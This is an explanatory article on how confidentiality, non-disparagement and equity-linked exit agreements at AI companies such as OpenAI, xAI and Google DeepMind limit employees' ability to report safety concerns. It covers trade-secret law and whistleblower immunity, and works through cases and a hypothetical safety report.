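# Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements and AI safety whistleblowing

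## What employees of AI companies sign, and what counts as whistleblowing

Like most technology companies, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use contracts to limit what their staff may disclose or say. Two kinds of term matter most. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids sharing information that the company treats as secret. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Confidentiality agreements are routine, and few people in the industry object to them as such. Non-disparagement clauses became a public dispute in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked some departing employees to sign one. About a week later, OpenAI released most of its former employees from those terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former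 Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

These contracts matter for AI safety because the people who sign them run the tests, see the incidents and know which precautions a company took or skipped. Some of them believe the systems could do serious harm. The same wording that bars employees from sharing a training method with a rival can also bar them from telling the public about a failed safety test. How far it restricts them depends on what they signed and whom they tell.

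### Papers on joining

A new employee usually signs an employment contract, an agreement about confidential information and inventions, and, if part of the pay is a stake in the company, an equity grant. In the second of these, the employee promises to keep the company's confidential information secret and to assign work-related inventions to the company. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, calls it the Employee Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement, while other employers call it a proprietary information and inventions agreement.

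One promise employees make is confidentiality. In LACI's *Sample Proprietary Information and Inventions Agreement*, a template from a Los Angeles start-up incubator, the employee promises not to tell anyone outside the company any proprietary information, and to share it with colleagues only as the job requires. The promise covers whatever information the contract defines as protected, and the definitions are broad. xAI's covers trade secrets, inventions, ideas and processes, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. A trade secret is only information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, so an employee can break the contract by disclosing something that isn't a trade secret. The promise also outlasts the job. The model text in Employment Law Information Network's *Confidentiality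 & Invention-Assignment Agreement* binds the employee during and after employment, with no end date in the promise itself.

Such agreements often make an exception for reports to the authorities. LACI's template, for example, lets employees give truthful information to any government agency about "potentially unlawful conduct". This exception does not cover disclosures to journalists, researchers or the public, or reports about a product launch that is dangerous but lawful. LACI wrote the template for start-ups in general, so it shows the common form of the exception, not what any particular AI company uses.

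The other promise is invention assignment, which gives the company ownership of what the employee creates in the job. Several states limit this. The Employment Law Information Network's text, citing section 2870 of the California Labor Code, exempts inventions that an employee develops on her own time, without the company's equipment or confidential information, and that are unrelated to its business. The assignment clearly covers a safety researcher's work, so the evaluations she designs and the reports she writes about them belong to her employer, and she has no right to take copies when she leaves.

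Agreements at this stage can include other restrictions too. A non-compete clause bars a person from working for a rival for some period after leaving. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes the use of these clauses at Google DeepMind, which is based in London. California does not enforce them, but British courts may if the terms are reasonable. Employees may also sign a non-disparagement clause long before they leave. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, found one with no time limit in a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's November 2026 article *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

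### Papers on leaving

The simplest exit document is a termination certificate, in which a departing employee confirms that they have returned or deleted all confidential material. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI required departing employees to sign one. In its *Complaint* (2025) against a former employee, Xuechen Li, xAI alleges that he breached both his joining agreement and his termination certificate, and that he misappropriated trade secrets.

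A separation agreement sets the terms of an employee's departure, typically by giving them something, such as severance pay, in return for promises. The main promise is usually a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer. The general release that OpenAI (2024) put to departing staff covers claims ranging from discrimination and unpaid bonuses to retaliation and whistleblowing, including claims the employee does not yet know about. California law would normally exclude unknown claims from a general release, so the signer waives that protection as well. The release does not affect claims that the law does not allow anyone to waive. A release of this kind does not stop employees from speaking, but it does stop them from suing over what the company did to them before they signed, including any punishment for having spoken up.

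A document titled "general release" may also contain promises about future conduct, as OpenAI's did. The best known of these is the non-disparagement clause. OpenAI's 2024 text covered any disparaging or derogatory statement to a third party made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm" the company's reputation. Unlike defamation law, which gives a remedy only against false statements, the clause had no exception for true ones.

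These agreements often include two less familiar terms, non-solicitation and non-interference. Non-solicitation is a promise not to recruit former colleagues and, in some versions, not to pursue the company's customers. Non-interference is a vaguer promise not to disturb the company's relationships; OpenAI's version named current and prospective employees, suppliers, vendors and investors, among others. Neither is mainly meant to restrict speech, but a former employee who urged investors to hold back until the company improved its testing could, on a broad reading, breach a non-interference clause without revealing a secret or saying anything derogatory.

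An exit agreement can also forbid the signer to reveal its terms, usually with exceptions for a lawyer, an accountant and close family. It can require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of open court. When an agreement does both, current employees have little chance of learning what they may be asked to sign when they leave.

### Vesting, private shares and tender offers

Clauses like these carry more weight when money depends on them, and at AI companies much of the money is equity. An equity grant promises an employee a number of shares or similar units, which she earns gradually through a process called vesting. If a grant of 4,000 units vests evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after two and a half years has 2,500 vested units, and the other 1,500 normally go back to the company. Most people regard vested units as theirs for good, like salary they have already been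 paid. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers instead let employees keep their vested units only if they signed the release.

Employees of private companies usually cannot sell their vested shares right away. The shares do not trade on any exchange, and *Selling private company stock*, a guide from the equity software firm Carta, explains that staff typically have to wait until the company lists on a stock market or is acquired. Companies may also restrict private sales. If a company stays private for a decade, an employee can hold valuable shares and be unable to use them to pay a tax bill or a lawyer.

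Holders of private equity usually sell it through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some or all of their equity to the company or to outside investors. Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer* explains that the company decides who is eligible, the price is set beforehand, and holders have a fixed period, typically 20 business days, in which to accept. Carta's *A founder’s guide to the tender offer* adds that the company and the participating investors typically agree on the price. Such sales used to be occasional, but *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a note for private companies by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes recurring programmes as increasingly common.

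A company's control over who is eligible for its tender offers can discourage former employees from speaking out. An excluded former employee keeps her equity, but may have no other chance to sell it until the company goes public or is acquired. Because the company can choose whom to exclude, former employees may worry about being excluded even if they have broken no agreement.

A stock-market listing weakens this hold because shareholders can then sell to anyone, though some restrictions remain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its listing in November 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, its employees may sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number, price and date in advance. These rules limit when employees can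 sell, and are meant to prevent insider trading, not criticism. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, put OpenAI's listing in 2027, so its current and former staff still hold private equity.

### Reporting, leaking and criticising

People use "whistleblowing" loosely for any time an insider speaks up, but it helps to separate three acts when discussing the contracts above and the law.

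An employee can report a concern through a protected channel, meaning to a recipient recognised by law or by the company's own policy. This gives her some protection against retaliation, meaning dismissal, loss of pay or equity, or other harm inflicted because she spoke. If the protection comes from a law, the report is a protected disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline among the outside authorities that staff may approach without telling the company first. Such a report may well contain confidential information. Its protection depends on who receives it and what it concerns, and each statute sets different rules for both.

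Leaking is passing non-public information to outsiders who have no standing to receive it, such as a journalist or a competitor. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct alongside theft and fraud, and asks staff to report them. Leakers' motives vary widely. An engineer who gives source code to a rival and a researcher who sends a newspaper an alarming test result break the same confidentiality clause, but the two acts are morally very different. Leaks made for good reasons can also do harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a paper on how to report dangerous abilities in AI models, warns that people who lack a trusted channel may go public too early and so alert malicious users to what a model can do.

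Whether giving a document to a reporter is a breach of contract or lawful whistleblowing can change with circumstances. OpenAI's policy has an appendix for the European Union, where the law may protect a disclosure to the media if, for example, the employee first reported to the company or an authority and nobody acted in time, or if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent.

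A confidentiality clause does not cover public criticism that reveals no secret, but a non-disparagement clause can. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, objected in interviews to the company's military work, citing a Pentagon contract and an Israeli cloud-computing contract that were already public. She told the BBC that because of the non-disparagement clause, she was not supposed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch says he first raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026, and when nothing changed he criticised it publicly in October.

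### Which clause covers which information

Sorting the information by type makes the effect of each clause easier to see.

| Type of information | Does a confidentiality clause forbid disclosing it? | Does a non-disparagement clause forbid disclosing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical know-how: methods, code, training recipes | Yes | Generally no, since a recipe says nothing bad about the company |
| Evidence of danger: test results, incidents, skipped safeguards | Yes, if it is not public, apart from protected disclosures | Yes, if it reflects badly on the company, apart from protected disclosures |
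| Opinion or public facts | No | Yes, if critical |

The table describes typical wording. A particular contract may be narrower, and courts may refuse to enforce part of it. Under the typical wording, evidence of danger is the only type of information that both clauses cover. If a company gives up its non-disparagement clause, its former staff can state opinions and discuss public facts, but the confidentiality clause still covers test results. OpenAI's position fits this pattern. In publishing its policy in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns, which it said it protects, and revealing trade secrets, which its agreements still prohibit for current and former employees except in protected disclosures. It gave national security as a reason. The distinction is clear enough for source code but much less clear for a report showing that a safeguard failed, which may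 both raise a concern and contain a trade secret.

### Why staff matter as a source

Restrictions on employees would matter less if regulators and the public had other ways to learn of dangers, but in 2024 they had few. The companies tested their own unreleased models and held the results. In June of that year, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the companies had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories had an interest in the matter, since some were under such restrictions themselves. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper on government reporting in general published a month later, identified much the same gap. Companies had reasons not to pass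 worrying evaluation results to the US government, no clear office existed to receive voluntary reports, and many employees and outside evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements.

That paper went too far in stating that AI companies' employees had no whistleblower protections. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer cited in Whistleblower Network News's account of the letter, argued that about 45 states, including California, recognise exceptions that could cover a valid warning of catastrophe even where nobody has broken a law. An engineer who spoke out would still have had to risk her career on such an argument. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observed that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the large models.

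The companies' duties have grown since. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to report incidents. The paper also concedes that developers may be reluctant to disclose practices that show their internal processes to be inadequate. A reporting duty relies on the company to recognise an incident and describe it honestly, and employees are well placed to notice when it fails to do so. In remarks to The Washington Post in late 2026, reported in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, a Google DeepMind employee claimed that disclosure by staff is often the only way people find out about harms. It is hard to check how often this is true, because undisclosed harms leave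 no public trace.

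## How a confidentiality clause covers evidence of danger along with technical know-how

The confidentiality terms of two AI companies are public. xAI quoted its joining agreement in its lawsuit against Xuechen Li, and OpenAI's 2024 general release restated the confidentiality promise employees had made on joining. Both cover much more than source code.

### What the clause covers, and for how long

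xAI's agreement defines confidential information to include all confidential knowledge, data or information belonging to the company. Its list of examples includes a catch-all for any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, whether or not it is technical. That wording covers a failed safety test, because a rival's sales staff could show the result to customers.

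OpenAI's definition was just as wide. OpenAI claimed as proprietary any confidential information an employee learned on the job that related to its business or that of its customers, suppliers and affiliates. Its examples included trade secrets and data, as well as forecasts, policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". The signer promised not to use or disclose any of this, "or anything relating to it", without written consent from the chief operating officer. Because the definition includes practices, it covers a company's habit of cutting safety tests short.

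Neither promise has an end date, so test results for a model the company withdrew years ago stay confidential until they become public.

xAI's requirement that departing staff hand back or delete everything extends to their own devices, which the company may check. A researcher who keeps an evaluation report as proof of what she saw therefore breaches the agreement before she has shown the report to anyone.

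Under exceptions in OpenAI's release, signers could give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations, though they gave up any money they might have won from OpenAI as a result. They could also obey a court order if they disclosed only what it required and promptly notified the company's human resources department. They still could not give information to journalists or researchers, as under LACI's template, or to foreign governments. The exceptions applied only to the release, and the joining agreement stayed in force, so a careful employee had to check both documents.

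### What the company can claim for a breach

Under the release, OpenAI could claim damages, an injunction (a court order to stop the breach), its legal fees and the return of whatever it had given in exchange for the signature, including equity. xAI's staff agree in advance that any actual or threatened violation causes "immediate and irreparable injury", which a company normally has to prove to obtain an injunction. They also agree that xAI need not post a bond, the security that compensates a defendant if an early order turns out to be wrong. A court can still decide for itself, but the employee starts from a weaker position.

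Injunctions probably matter more than damages here, because the harm from a leaked test result is hard to measure in dollars and a court can act fast. xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. On 2 September, Courthouse News reported, Judge Rita Lin ordered him to hand over his devices and temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other xAI competitor. She also barred him from communicating about generative AI. The order shows that a court can restrict what a person says, as well as what he keeps, early in a case. But by xAI's account Li had admitted in writing to taking files, and a judge might treat a researcher with a safety concern very differently.

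### Why safety evidence falls inside it

Safety evidence describes the system that the company wants to keep secret. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The test report gives a score, explains how the testers obtained it and usually compares it with the previous model's score. If the report attributes a higher score to a change in training, a rival who reads it learns that the change works. Similarly, an incident log that explains why a safeguard failed has to describe how the safeguard works.

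Staff have good reason to put the score, the failure and the cause in one document, because the people who must fix a problem need all three. As a result, the most useful safety reports are often the hardest to share.

AI companies also claim performance figures as trade secrets. In a separate suit accusing OpenAI of poaching its staff and their secrets, xAI listed "confidential performance metrics" among its trade secrets, next to product roadmaps and vendor pricing, according to Beck Reed Riden. The phrase most naturally describes how well a product works, but a dangerous-capability score can measure that too, because skill at finding software flaws makes a model both more dangerous and easier to sell. Judge Lin, who also heard this suit, dismissed it for a second time in June 2026. *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that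 she held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. That reasoning leaves open whether such metrics qualify as trade secrets.

The public sees the effect of such a clause mainly in how vague the warnings are. When the Right to Warn signatories spoke out in June 2024, Casey Newton noted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) that press coverage contained one specific complaint, which was that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin, but the signatories may also have had little more to report. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and that is a drawback of the clause even for people who doubt the warnings.

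### The trade-secret law behind the clause

A company that wants to stop a disclosure can rely on trade secret law as well as the contract. Chapter 90 of title 18 of the US Code protects trade secrets, and in 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act gave companies the right to sue in federal court.

The statute's definition of a trade secret covers business information as well as scientific and technical information, provided the information is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, facts that an employee has memorised can qualify, so an employee can take a trade secret with her even if she leaves every file behind.

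Confidentiality agreements help a company show that it took reasonable steps to keep its information secret. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI attached several of them to its complaint as proof of such steps. This explains some of the agreements' breadth. A company whose staff may share information freely will later struggle to show a court that it kept that information secret, so its lawyers have every reason to define confidential information broadly.

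Anyone who discloses a trade secret without consent, knowing she had a duty to keep it, commits misappropriation, even if she made no money and dealt with no rival. In a civil suit, a researcher who gives a trade secret to a newspaper is therefore in much the same position as an engineer who gives it to a competitor. The criminal offences are narrower. Theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen years, requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so. Someone who leaks a test result purely as a warning would usually commit neither offence.

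In a civil case, a court can award the company its actual losses plus whatever the other side gained. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that sum on top, plus legal fees. If the losses and gains came to $3 million, the total could reach $9 million before fees.

### The immunity for reports of suspected violations

Congress recognized that companies might use these remedies against people who report crimes. Senators Leahy and Grassley proposed an amendment to protect confidential disclosures to the government or in a court filing, and in 2016 Congress enacted such an immunity as section 1833(b). In the text that WIPO reproduces, a person is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also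 include the secret in a court document filed under seal, which the public cannot read. If she sues her employer for punishing her over the report, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

This protection is real and in some respects generous. An employee needs only to suspect a violation of law, and she can take the documents to a lawyer before deciding whether to report it. Until 2016, the statute's exception applied only if the agency had authority over the violation, so employees had to work out which agency to approach.

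The law also requires employers to mention the immunity in any agreement with an employee about confidential information, or to refer there to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that employee. In the example above, its claim would fall from as much as $9 million to $3 million. OpenAI's 2024 release did not mention the immunity in its own text, although the joining agreement attached to it may have.

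### What the immunity leaves out

The largest gap concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose a company publicly promises to delay any model that fails a certain test, then releases one that failed. If no law makes the promise binding, an employee who sends the results to an official is not reporting a suspected violation, so the immunity does not protect her. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* criticized whistleblower law in general for focusing on illegal activity when many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated.

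The gap narrows as legislators turn safety practices into legal duties. Once a law such as California's SB 53 requires a company to report certain incidents, hiding one becomes a violation that an employee can suspect and report. This does not require Congress to amend section 1833(b). An employee still has to know the new duties well enough to recognise a breach, and the section does not define how strong her suspicion must be.

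Disclosure to the public, a reporter or an independent safety researcher has no protection. On the ordinary reading of "Federal, State, or local government official", disclosure to a foreign authority has none either, so a London researcher who took a US company's test results to the British government would need another source of protection. European Union trade-secret rules have their own exceptions.

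The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, and breach of contract is a different kind of claim. Other laws can stop a company from enforcing a contract against someone who reports to the authorities, but this one does not expressly do so. The immunity also covers only the disclosure of trade secrets, so its wording does not protect someone who discloses an embarrassing memo that is confidential but has no commercial value. The word "solely" may cause trouble too, because people often have mixed motives. If an employee reports a suspected violation partly in the hope of delaying a launch, the company's lawyers could argue that the immunity does not apply. The section also does not excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a restricted folder to find evidence.

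### The case for secrecy

The arguments for keeping AI companies' secrets are strong, and some of them are safety arguments.

Theft by departing staff is a real risk. xAI alleges that Li, one of its first twenty or so engineers, sold about $7 million of his shares and copied company files to his own storage on the day he completed the second sale. Three days later he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and then signed a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI says he deleted his system logs and renamed the files to hide the copying, which it discovered only about two weeks later, in a routine review of its security software. xAI is an interested party when it estimates that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars, but advanced models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Much of that money goes on finding out what does not work, which a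 rival with the finished recipe can skip, and no court can make the rival's staff forget the recipe afterwards.

Theft by states is more worrying. In July 2024 The New York Times reported a previously undisclosed breach at OpenAI, in an article that The Star ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A government that stole a trained model could run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Anyone who believes that these systems could cause a catastrophe should therefore want companies to guard them closely, and should hesitate before weakening the contracts that help protect them.

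Secrecy also limits misuse. A thorough test report may describe the prompts and steps that led a model to give dangerous help, so publishing it would also publish instructions for misuse. Redaction can remove some of this risk, but only if the person doing it recognises every dangerous detail, and an employee acting alone and in a hurry may miss some.

The argument from candour applies to drafts and opinions more than to technology. Safety work depends on people writing down half-formed worries, including ones that turn out to be wrong. If they expect their notes to appear in a newspaper, they will write fewer, and company lawyers will encourage this. A rule that let employees publish anything could therefore reduce the evidence available to publish. The size of this effect is hard to measure, but it is plausible, since colleagues already move some conversations from email to the telephone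 to avoid leaving a record.

These arguments do not apply equally to everything the clause covers. The case for protecting a trained model, its code and its training methods is very strong, and the Right to Warn signatories accepted it by making an exception for trade secrets. There is only a weak case for hiding the mere fact that a safeguard failed from a government agency that is itself bound to secrecy. Rivals and thieves gain little from such a report, and candour suffers only if staff believe the agency will use their drafts against them. Candour is the better argument against disclosure to the press.

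### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI's dismissal of a safety researcher in April 2024 shows how much can depend on the definition of confidential information. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team dedicated to keeping AI safe for society, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on safety. It was not clear at the time what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous autumn.

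Aschenbrenner says his trouble at OpenAI began with a memo warning that the Chinese Communist Party might steal the company's "key algorithmic secrets." Futurism reports his claim that HR called the memo racist and unconstructive. He shared it with the board, and according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that this made the company's leaders very unhappy and that he received an official warning.

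The alleged leak was a different document, which Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in remarks that NDTV quoted. He said that this kind of sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time. By his account, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which it considered confidential. He also claimed the company told him that he was being fired, rather than given a second warning, because of the security memo.

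OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that raising them "did not lead to his separation", The Star reported. According to CryptoSlate, she also rejected his description of OpenAI's security, including the breach, which she said the company had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined.

Aschenbrenner was in dispute with a former employer when he told his story. In its statement, as these reports quote it, OpenAI responds to the charge about the memo but does not describe the document he shared. An outsider cannot tell which account of the motive is right, but he could have breached his duty even if the company's real objection was to the memo. OpenAI's 2024 release listed "strategies" and "forecasts" as proprietary information, and a date by which the company plans for AGI is arguably both. Under wording like that, sending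 out a safety plan with one planning date in it could be a breach. A definition this broad gives an employer a valid reason to dismiss nearly anyone who discusses work with outsiders, so the employer can choose whom to dismiss.

In his memo, Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI should guard its algorithms more closely, but he thought it normal to discuss safety planning with people outside the company. The dispute was partly about who decides which information must stay secret.

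### Splitting a safety report

If a company could separate know-how from evidence of danger in its documents, it could keep the know-how confidential and let staff share the evidence. The invented case of Larkfield, a developer about to release a model, shows how far that works. Its safety team has written a report with five findings.

| Finding in the report | What a regulator needs from it | What a competitor could use |
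|---|---|---|
| The model solved 14 of 20 tasks in a test of help with making dangerous viruses. Larkfield's own limit for release without extra safeguards is 10. | All of it | Very little |
| It solved only 6 until the testers trained it on 3,000 worked solutions and gave it 50 attempts at each task. | The method, to judge whether 6 or 14 is the realistic figure | The method, which could improve a rival's model on ordinary tasks |
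| A filter for dangerous requests failed for nine hours and let 412 through, because it had stopped checking long conversations. | The scale, the cause and whether Larkfield has fixed it | Part of the filter's design |
| The score rose sharply after Larkfield changed its mix of training data. | Whether the next model is likely to be more dangerous | The new mix |
| Managers refused the team's request for two more weeks of testing. | All of it | The launch schedule, at most |

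Much of the report's evidence of danger can be separated from its technical know-how. A researcher could state that the model exceeded Larkfield's own limit and that managers refused further testing, and a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model. She could add that the filter failed for nine hours and let 412 requests through, without giving the cause.

The method behind the score is a harder case. Without it, Larkfield can reply that ordinary users would get a result of 6, well under the limit, and a reader who has only the two numbers cannot judge that reply, because it depends on how difficult the extra steps are. If a university laboratory could assemble 3,000 worked solutions, 14 is the figure that matters. But a full description of those steps would help a rival, and would be even more useful to someone who wants to make a virus.

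The finding about training data cannot be separated into a safety warning and technical know-how. The team worries that the new data mix is what makes the model better at this kind of work, and that the next model will go further. Without the mix, the warning is a prediction that nobody outside Larkfield can check, but including the mix would reveal how to reproduce the result. Larkfield's competitors may be the ones who most need the warning, if they are about to make the same change.

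The difficulty arises mainly with disclosure to the public, because a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the whole report. An employee may not be allowed to send it to the regulator, however. Larkfield set the limit of 10 itself, and if no law makes that limit binding, releasing the model breaks no law and section 1833(b) does not protect her. The section might protect her if she reports the filter failure, provided the law required Larkfield to report it and she suspects that it did not.

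Even the most carefully edited extract would breach a clause like xAI's. The sentence about the limit reveals no method, and a trade-secret claim over it would be weak. But the contract still covers it because it isn't public and a competitor could use it against Larkfield. Removing the company's know-how therefore protects the employee only if the agreement lets her publish what remains.

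## How OpenAI's exit agreement tied vested equity to silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, which a confidentiality clause alone would still allow. It told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms that month and published leaked copies of the documents, which show how the arrangement worked, from the grant of equity to the threat to take it away.

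### The condition in the equity papers

OpenAI used exit agreements before its employees had equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers use, traces the agreements back to at least 2017. A former employee from that year replied that the agreement then made no threat about equity, because OpenAI was still purely a non-profit and its staff had none. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the threat dated from 2019.

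By 2023, OpenAI's staff held units in Aestas Management Company, which held units in Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for both sets of units. The agreement is closer to a contract between a company and its owners than to an incorporation document, which is what Vox calls it. Under its standard schedule, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly parts over the next three years.

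An employee who left OpenAI had 60 days to deliver "a general release of claims" against the company and its other members. If she did not, her units were reduced to zero as of the day she left, and she had to repay anything the company had distributed to her since. The release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, so in practice OpenAI could write it. The agreement set a few limits on the release. For example, OpenAI could not require her to give up claims about events after she left. The section on releases did not mention criticism of the company, so an employee who read it would have expected to give up only her right to sue.

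The exit letter did not correct that impression. In it, OpenAI confirmed the employee's resignation and told her that her units would stop vesting on her last day. It said she had to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep her vested units, and that it would provide the agreement separately.

### What the release added

The document that followed was a general release, as the letter had promised, but it also contained the non-disparagement, non-interference and confidentiality promises described earlier. Piper reported that it forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. The non-disparagement clause has that effect because it has no end date, though it does not use those words.

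The promise to keep the agreement secret applies "now and forever". It expressly covers the agreement's terms but not its existence, though a person can hardly mention that she has signed a non-disparagement clause without disclosing a term. If one of the few people she was allowed to tell, such as her lawyer, told anybody else, she was in breach. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) gives this secrecy as one reason so few former employees were talking about the company.

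*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* first described the non-interference clause as a ban on anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships, and the post was later updated with a note that he might be right. The wording supports his reading, since it covers interference with relationships and does not mention the company's value. The liability clause is less open to a mild reading, because a signer who broke her promises owed "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The post describes a theoretical worst case in which a critical blog article leaves its writer owing more than she owns, but it does not report any lawsuit of that kind.

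A contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something of value. In the release, OpenAI offered no severance pay and only let the signer keep units that had already vested. OpenAI could argue that this was worth something because the units had always come with a condition. But the condition in the Aestas agreement was a release of claims. An employee could reply that giving up her right to sue was enough to meet it, and that OpenAI had therefore offered her nothing for her silence.

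Departing employees had to sign the agreement to keep their vested equity, and those who signed could still lose it if they broke their silence. Their promises had no end date, so OpenAI could take the units back for a breach at any time.

### Seven days to sign

The equity papers gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if she did not sign it within seven days. If she missed that deadline, she needed OpenAI to send her another copy before the 60 days ran out, and neither the letter nor the release required it to.

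Vox saw the seven-day limit applied in two cases. One former employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing could affect their equity, adding, "we're just doing things by the book."

Signers had only a week to find an employment lawyer, and the 25-paragraph agreement was hard to understand without one. One paragraph required them to confirm that they were acting without duress and that they either had a lawyer or had chosen not to have one. OpenAI could cite that statement if a signer later claimed the company had rushed her.

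Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have done so. That estimate is based on an incomplete list of former staff rather than a count of signatures, and it may include people who never received the agreement. Vox's account of the pressure comes from documents that former employees chose to give a reporter, and people with worse experiences are more likely to do that. But the seven-day limit was part of the release, so it probably applied to many others.

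### From cancelling equity to blocking its sale

One former employee refused to sign the papers and sought legal advice. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. In new papers, the company warned that if he did not sign, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other sales it might arrange. The second set of papers suggests that the original deadline was less final than OpenAI's emails implied.

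The change made legal sense. If OpenAI had canceled his units, it would have had to defend taking back pay he had already earned. The 2023 agreement gave the company several kinds of power over vested units and expressly allowed it to exclude him from a sale, which only required leaving him off a list.

| Power under the 2023 agreement | When the company could use it | What happened to the vested units |
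|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for lack of a release | The employee did not deliver an acceptable release within 60 days of leaving | They fell to zero |
| Cancellation after removal | The company removed the holder on certain grounds, such as a good-faith finding that keeping her would be materially adverse to its interests | They fell to zero, if the company chose |
| Forced purchase | At any time after the employee left | The company bought them for cash at "Fair Market Value" |
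| Choice of sellers | In every tender offer | They stayed in place, but the manager decided who could sell, how many units and at what price |
| Consent to transfers | Whenever a holder wanted to pass them on | They stayed with the holder unless the company agreed |

Vox described the power to cancel after removal as covering any employee the company dismissed. The text is somewhat narrower, because it also required one of the listed grounds. Still, a company could easily persuade itself that a prominent critic was materially adverse to its interests. It is unclear whether OpenAI could use this power against someone who had already left.

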